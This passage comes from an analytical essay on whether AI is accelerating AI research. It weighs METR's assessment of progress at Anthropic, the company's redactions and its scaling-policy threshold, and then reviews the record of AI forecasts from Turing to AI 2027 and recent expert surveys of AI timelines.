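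The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried different choices in the analysis, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, the important choice was the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

This matters because points on such an index have no natural size. Analysts can see that one model solves tasks another can't, but they have to assume how much harder those tasks are. If the tasks that separate the newest models were only half as far apart in difficulty as METR's main analysis assumes, recent growth would be half as fast, and a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 0.95, which means no acceleration.

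| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with the release of Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, with the release of Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times (perhaps 1.3 or 3) |

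METR's main estimate is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. More importantly, those models made a lasting change in the rate of growth look more plausible. The results from the public models alone could be explained by a single large jump with Claude Mythos Preview and ordinary progress before and after it, but in that case the unreleased models should have fallen back to the old rate.

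The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later acceleration and weaken the case for the higher figure. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the others a poor standard of comparison and partly support the higher figure.

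METR's overall judgement, based on more than the index, is that progress on well-specified tasks has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed, and they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. At 1.3, a year would bring as much progress as about 16 months did at the earlier rate, which would be useful to a company but a modest start for an intelligence explosion.

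METR lists several reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. But further automation of research could already be pushing the pace above that estimate.

### How much of it comes from AI

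A company can improve its models faster for many reasons that have nothing to do with a self-programming system, the most obvious being a bigger training run. Anthropic showed a jump in its results with Mythos, and METR is confident that greater training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, because growth in that compute had not sped up.

Hiring is another possible cause of the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, another said that coding a single idea once took one or two days, so some experiments never happened. The researcher added that AI now helps researchers test many more ideas. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

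METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic was then improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR calls the judgement substantially uncertain. It published no breakdown of AI's contribution to the separate stages of training, so outsiders can't see how it arrived at 80 per cent.

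AI contributed mostly by helping people. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might do so soon. This help creates some feedback, since a better model helps researchers build the next one faster. But as long as people have to take part in every important step, their speed limits the pace of progress.

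METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress within the next 12 months, such as a lack of data, new algorithmic ideas, or compute for training and experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but it is not confident in this conclusion either, because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. The conclusion also covers only one of the fifty years in question.

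### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR gave the company a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR wrote that, because of the redactions, the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

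Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the day METR published. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement. His argument is reasonable, because if a particular use of AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, a competitor would want to know. But the same secrecy would also protect a mistaken conclusion from criticism, and outsiders can't tell whether it is doing so.

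Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. In September, Anthropic had reported that between 6 and 12 per cent of its compute, depending on the type of research, went to safety monitoring. The outside check could have tested that account.

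METR disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. Neither is an obvious reason to exaggerate the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

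### Whether the figures fit together

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. AI improves through better software and more training compute. If the growth in compute stays the same, software must do all the extra work, so software progress has to more than double for overall progress to double. She suggests a factor of 2 to 3, allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's part in it.
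2. If research labour and compute for experiments matter equally to progress in software, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months, the necessary uplift might be about 10 times.
4. Anthropic's employees report an uplift of about 12 times, which is close to that.

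The first step is easy to check with an example. Suppose an index used to rise 10 points a year, 5 from software and 5 from training compute. For it to rise 20 points a year with the same growth in compute, software has to contribute 15, three times as much as before.

A tenfold uplift here means the same people do everything ten times as fast, as in Redwood Research's formula. Cotra's estimate is very sensitive to the size of the acceleration. The figures below use her first two steps, with equal contributions from software and training compute, and count only the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI.

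| Overall acceleration | Speed-up in software progress from AI | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 3 times | 4.2 times | 18 times |

METR would not be surprised by any of these accelerations, so the uplift could be from about 2 to 18 even before the third step. The agreement with the Slack polls is therefore weaker support than it seems, particularly since METR considers the polls very loose evidence.

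The calculation can also be used to argue against METR's estimate. In April 2026, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was giving Anthropic a fourfold uplift in Cotra's strict sense. Anyone who still thinks so should conclude that the acceleration is closer to 1.3 than to 1.9, or that something other than AI caused more of it. The lowest uplift in the table, 2.2 times, is close to the twofold gain in value that people reported in METR's survey. But Redwood's doubts date from April, and Anthropic's internal models had improved a good deal by October.

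More compute for experiments is the most serious alternative explanation for the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but Anthropic also needs chips to test ideas, and having more chips for this would speed up research even without help from AI. In Cotra's model, labour and experiments count equally, so compute for experiments would need to rise by the same 4 to 9 times to produce the speed-up on its own. That increase would be on top of the growth that supported the earlier pace.

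Anthropic may have been able to pay for some of the extra compute for experiments. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But he points out that Anthropic had already been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. Steady revenue growth, even if very fast, doesn't by itself explain why a company's research would suddenly speed up. A smaller rise in compute for experiments could still have contributed alongside help from AI, but there is too little public evidence to say how much each contributed.

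If METR's main figures are right, they give some reason to think that labour can replace compute more easily than the pessimistic growth models assume. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute, no amount of extra labour could make research more than about 2.2 times as fast on a given supply of chips. A speed-up of 2.4 times from AI would be just over that limit, but the conflict would disappear if the overall acceleration were even slightly below 1.9.

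The figures give less support to the claim that each improvement makes the next one easier. METR compared the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it. That ratio would be the same whether research had moved to a higher speed and stayed there or was still getting faster. Cotra replies that AI's help must be growing even to hold the new pace, because the remaining discoveries are harder. She thinks it is natural to expect that help to grow fast enough to raise the pace further. Another year of scores will make this easier to judge.

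### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version of July 2026, the company meets it under two conditions:

- It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
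- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her case is strong on the second condition, which requires only that AI be a plausible cause. The first is harder to settle. METR's best estimate of the ratio is about 2, but its range extends well below that and applies only to well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall progress. METR also compared the new rate with an average for March 2024 to October 2025, a period it thinks may have been unusually slow. If it was, the fastest sustained rate may have been higher than that average, which would lower the ratio. The word "expects" helps Cotra's case, because a company that expects a doubling meets the condition before it has measured one.

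In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). It also said that it was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa reports that in this version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

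METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said the public version overall understated the acceleration. The criticism is fair, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, and readers told only that the figure was below 2 would have been misled about how close it was.

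A second METR document from 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models that Anthropic had by 15 July. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before models become dangerous.

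Anthropic has since moved closer to Cotra's view. In early November, it told investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. A few days later, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to its policy and what new safety and security measures it was taking.

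## How earlier forecasts turned out

METR's findings cover about a year of faster progress at one company, while the forecast covers fifty years. The record of earlier forecasts goes back to 1950, and many of the dates they gave for the arrival of intelligent machines have passed.

### The famous dates

Turing made the forecast that is easiest to check. He wrote that by about 2000 an average interrogator in the five-minute imitation game would have at most a "70 per cent chance of making the right identification". No program met that standard in 2000. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that interrogators in five-minute tests took GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular kind of person, for the human 73 per cent of the time, so the forecast came true about 25 years late. Turing also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting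 to be contradicted", but whether machines think is still disputed.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century", but nobody did. Forecasts made at slightly better than even odds often fail, so this miss alone doesn't show that he was unreasonable, though his earlier guess of 1978 failed too. Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, was more definite, predicting in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. They could not do so in 1985 and still can't.

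Vinge's forecast is harder to judge because he gave two dates. The thirty years he first mentioned ended in 2023 without a machine more intelligent than humans, but his outer limit of 2030 has not passed.

In a 2008 article for Scientific American, Moravec predicted that by 2010 (later in the article, "perhaps by 2010") there would be mobile robots as big as people, with abilities like a lizard's, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He was wrong, although by his own account computers were already fast enough. He thought such a robot needed 20,000 million instructions per second, and he said a few high-end desktop computers already did 50,000 million. He also predicted a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040 and robots that surpass people "well before 2050". The article gave no dates for the mouse-like and monkey-like stages he expected before then.

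Kurzweil's best-known short-range prediction, quoted in *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), is that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". Whether a computer has already passed depends on the version of the test, because five minutes with an ordinary interrogator is much easier than several hours with an expert who knows the weaknesses of language models.

| Forecast | What had to happen | Date | Result by late 2026 |
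|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | success in the five-minute imitation game | about 2000 | missed, met about 25 years late |
| Turing, 1950 | people accept talk of machines thinking | about 2000 | disputed |
| Good, 1962 | machines that design better machines | 1978 | missed |
| Simon, 1965 | machines can do any human work | 1985 | missed |
| Good, 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | missed |
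| Moravec, 2008 | person-sized robots that do simple chores | 2010 | missed |
| Kurzweil | a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | not yet due, disputed whether already met |
| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | not yet due |
| Moravec, 2008 | a mobile robot with human intellectual abilities | 2040 | not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | the singularity | 2045 | not yet due |
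| Moravec, 2008 | robots more intelligent than people | before 2050 | not yet due |

None of these forecasters can yet claim an undisputed success on time, and every clear miss was too early.

### Ninety-five predictions

Famous forecasts are a poor sample, because people tend to remember the boldest ones. Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

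Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he took that year. This sometimes required a judgement call. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis by a group that studies AI forecasts, points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but Armstrong's method could put them fifty years apart.

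Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years, so many of them had to be badly wrong. Predictions also clustered at 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 others (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at making these predictions.

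One popular explanation for why forecasts cluster about twenty years ahead is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem important but can't be proved wrong during the researcher's career. Another theory is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions and found that only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts also found practically no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI (r = −0.017).

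### A misread column and a biased sample

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. Only predictions marked "expert authority" were counted as expert predictions, so an expert who gave a model or an argument was counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was an error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field.

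| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The people who set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for human-level AI, were far more optimistic than other AI researchers. Every group except "others" still prefers dates 10 to 25 years away, though some of the groups are tiny. The new table shows that experts' forecasts differ from other people's, but not that experts are more accurate.

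Selection also distorts the record. People who think human-level AI is close are more likely to go into the field, and AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this biases expert forecasts by decades. They are also more likely to publish. AI Impacts (2015) argues that somebody who expects AI within ten years will worry about it more, and so talk about it more, than somebody who expects it in a hundred. Good fits this description, since his 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

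The 63 respondents to a survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie in the early 1970s gave a median of fifty years, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. By contrast, all six public predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned-up collection were for less than thirty years. The survey median is rough, because respondents apparently could not choose anything between twenty and fifty years, but it suggests that Simon was a good deal more optimistic than his field.

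AI Impacts also rejects the argument that recent predictions must be flawed because they resemble the failed ones. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine have failed: three of the ten-year predictions, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of the total, because they come due first. If the failures in a real collection have the same mix of time spans as the whole collection, forecasting habits must have changed over time. The resemblance is therefore no evidence that new forecasters are repeating old mistakes.

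### Forecasters who expected too little

Since about 2022, forecasters have often underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about risks to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by 2025.

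| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

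The same people expected too much of climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million. Their mistake about AI was therefore not part of a general pessimism about technology.

A later panel made a similar error. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model that solves 20 per cent of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The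 experts' forecasts were still too low, but probably by less than reaching the 2030 figure five years early suggests.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores predictions by 421 people. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
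|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

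Even this optimistic group expected only about half the actual revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was several months old. Its forecasts for SWE-bench were too high, although OpenAI later found faulty tests in many of the benchmark's hardest problems, which may explain part of the shortfall. People who expected human-level machines before 2030 did about as well on these questions as people who expected them later, so accuracy about next year's benchmarks is little help in choosing between long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risks by 2100.

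Some forecasters still expect progress too soon. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a 2021 analysis of 64 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Then language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to Planned Obsolescence.

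Forecasts can also be too early for some tasks and too late for others. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* includes a table of milestones that AI researchers had forecast, which shows AI writing simple Python programs in 2021, five years earlier than they expected. The same researchers expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, but the table lists that as not yet achieved. Moravec's forecast for household robots was also too early. An intelligence explosion in software would not require robots that can fold laundry, but a forecast that machines will surpass people at all work cannot come true without them.

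### How AI 2027 is doing

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, published a forecast of the next five years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly everything right. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda, which did not appear. The blog's author had by then written a new scenario with Kokotajlo, so he was not a neutral judge, but anyone can check the dates.

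That scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates programming in early 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment from AI Futures Project, estimates that progress in 2025 on quantifiable measures ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

The scenario allowed 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027. At 65 per cent of the pace, that period takes about 32 months and ends in late 2027. The scenario's 33 months from April 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027 become 51, which moves superintelligence to mid-2029. The authors expect compute and staff to grow more slowly in future, and with that adjustment they get a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

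The 65 per cent is an average of very different results. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80 per cent time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The authors averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84.

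The authors were grading their own work, but they published all the predictions and results, and the verdict of "too slow" was unflattering. The scenario was also faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they started writing, as his co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication, it had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to a critic in a forum exchange with elifland, Lifland's account. Lifland replied that it's fine to write about the most likely single year, as long as the authors say so and the year isn't too far from their medians.

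The grade covers only 2025, and progress may since have caught up with the scenario on how much AI speeds up software research. The 2025 grading put this measure well behind, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's November findings on Anthropic imply a factor of about 2.4 under the assumptions used earlier, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 4.2. A comment on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders, says that revenue has also moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

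### What failed dates can show

Some people argue that today's AI forecasts deserve distrust because the field has been prone to over-hype since the beginning. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past forecasts for Open Philanthropy partly to see whether they justify that distrust. Simon's failed forecast is a good reason to distrust a confident date with no detailed argument behind it. But it shows only that human-level AI was not built within twenty years, which is compatible with success in a hundred.

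How much the failures should change someone's mind depends on what that person expected in the first place. Imagine two people in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Each believes that human-level AI has the same unknown chance of arriving every year. The optimist's initial estimate of this chance is 1 in 2 and the sceptic's is 1 in 300, and both lower their estimates after every year without success. By a general form of Laplace's rule of succession, after n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is

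m/(m + n + k − 1)

where 1 in k is the estimate for the first year.

| First-year estimate | Chance within 50 years, in 1956 | Chance within 50 years, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 41% |
| 1 in 300 | 14% | 12% |

Seventy years of failure greatly reduce the optimist's estimate, which started near certainty, but hardly change the estimate of the sceptic, who never expected quick success. Neither figure for 2026 is a serious forecast, since the calculation ignores everything researchers have achieved in those seventy years. It does show that failure alone can't bring the chance of success in the next fifty years close to zero unless that chance was already low.

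The old failures also matter less if their causes no longer apply. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning money and hard work, from progress that needs a new insight, which is harder to predict. People can estimate fairly well when a team will finish a video game, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from the nineteenth century. People who predicted AI from Moore's law assumed, usually without argument, that only grind remained, and in 1965 that was wrong. Anthropic claims that most progress now comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks. If that is true and stays true, today's forecasts should be more reliable.

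Very few fifty-year forecasts have come due. One made in 1976 is only now reaching its date. Turing died in 1954 and Vinge in 2024, both before their dates passed. Good and Simon lived to see theirs fail, but their forecasts covered only about 35 and 20 years. A forecaster who is forty in 2026 will be ninety in 2076. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts develop good judgement when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and long-range AI forecasters can do neither. They can, however, make predictions for the years in between, as *AI 2027* does, and use the results to correct their long-range forecasts.

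Long-range forecasts are often too vague to score when they come due. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it hard to learn much from old forecasts of ten years or more, because many were imprecise, the information needed to check them could be difficult to find, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Turing's forecast is unusual in giving a date, a time limit and a percentage.

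Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive by the date he forecast, so his claim that feedback would then cause an intelligence explosion remains untested.

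## What experts and forecasters expect now

Forecasters now have much more evidence than I. J. Good did, but their dates still differ by decades. In surveys, AI researchers' estimates for human-level machines range from the 2040s to the end of the century, depending on the question, while a few forecasters who follow the field closely expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five groups of forecasters, concludes that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

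### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. It conducted the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about 10 per cent replied. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

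Survey respondents in 2024 gave a combined estimate of 2042 for a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. The answer was 2098, 56 years after the date for every task. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Portfolio reports that the authors don't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that before answering the occupations question, people had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have reminded them of obstacles they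 might not think of when asked about "every task".

The answers about occupations have also moved a great deal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey, gives a 50 per cent date of 2116, 48 years earlier than the 2164 date from the 2022 survey. AI improved quickly in that time, but a change of that size suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate to begin with.

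The form of the question also affects forecasts, though to a lesser extent. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an AI milestone will have a given chance of being reached, and others for the chance that it will be reached by a given year. In its surveys, answers to the second form have tended to imply later dates.

For these reasons, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single median year. It combines the tasks and occupations questions and gets a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. A straight line between those points gives a chance of about 50 per cent by 2076, fifty years from now. These figures are for human-level machines and do not require an intelligence explosion.

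### Panels and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI. To count as AGI under its definition, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of that job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

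According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

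Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. If the remaining chance is spread evenly up to 2100, the chance by 2076 is about 66 per cent.

This multiplication is only approximate, because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Take three experts:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance it comes by 2050, if it comes | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
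|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 15% |

The first two medians multiply to 40 per cent, but the median expert in this group gives AGI by 2050 only a 15 per cent chance. With a different mix of opinions, the true median could be above 40 per cent. The institute would have to multiply each expert's own answers and then take the median of those products to get the right figure.

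The experts were also predicting what the panel would agree on, which differs slightly from predicting AGI, because a machine might meet the definition while half the panel disputed it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how readers mistook another of the panel's questions, about what other panellists would say, for one asking for a plain probability. If everybody expects 30 per cent of the panel to call progress "rapid", the average answer is 30 per cent, even though nobody thinks a majority will call it that. Such questions can be useful because people may answer more honestly about others than about themselves.

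Forecasts on Metaculus, a site where anyone can enter and update a forecast, are much earlier. At the end of July 2026, the median forecast among about 1,900 people there was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. To count, a single system must pass a long conversational test with expert judges, do well on exam and programming questions, and direct a robot that assembles a model car. That is demanding, but much less so than outperforming strong professionals in every office job.

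| Who answered | When | Event | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, for AI Impacts | December 2024 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers, for AI Impacts | December 2024 | machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | about 2058 |
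| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | one system passes the site's set of tests | October 2032 |

(The date of 2058 comes from the same approximate multiplication.)

Some researchers think AGI already exists when it is defined more loosely. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026 and described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 per cent said it already existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. About 26 per cent thought AI could already improve itself recursively, and 21 per cent expected this within two years. But the poll's description of self-improvement allowed for some human involvement, so a respondent could have been thinking of the way Anthropic's researchers already use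 Claude. The sample is too small to compare closely with the larger surveys.

### From human level to superintelligence

None of these dates is for superintelligence. A machine that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every office job would change the economy, but it might still be worse at AI research than the best AI researchers.

AI Impacts has also presented respondents with an argument much like Good's, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2023, a majority gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. In 2022, AI Impacts also asked how soon after high-level machine intelligence there would be machines vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 60 per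 cent chance within thirty.

Researchers who accept those figures therefore expect machines to surpass people eventually, but probably not in a sudden explosion. With a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and a 60 per cent chance of vastly superhuman machines within thirty years of that, the chance of both by 2072 is about 30 per cent. Including machines that reach human level after 2042 would raise this somewhat. The occupations question gives a much lower figure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts the chance that machines can do every occupation at 10 per cent by 2037, and 60 per cent of that is 6 per cent by 2067.

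The two results differ fivefold mainly because of how AI Impacts worded the first question. Both also combine medians from different years, so neither is itself a survey result. No large survey of AI researchers has included a direct question about the chance of superintelligence by 2076.

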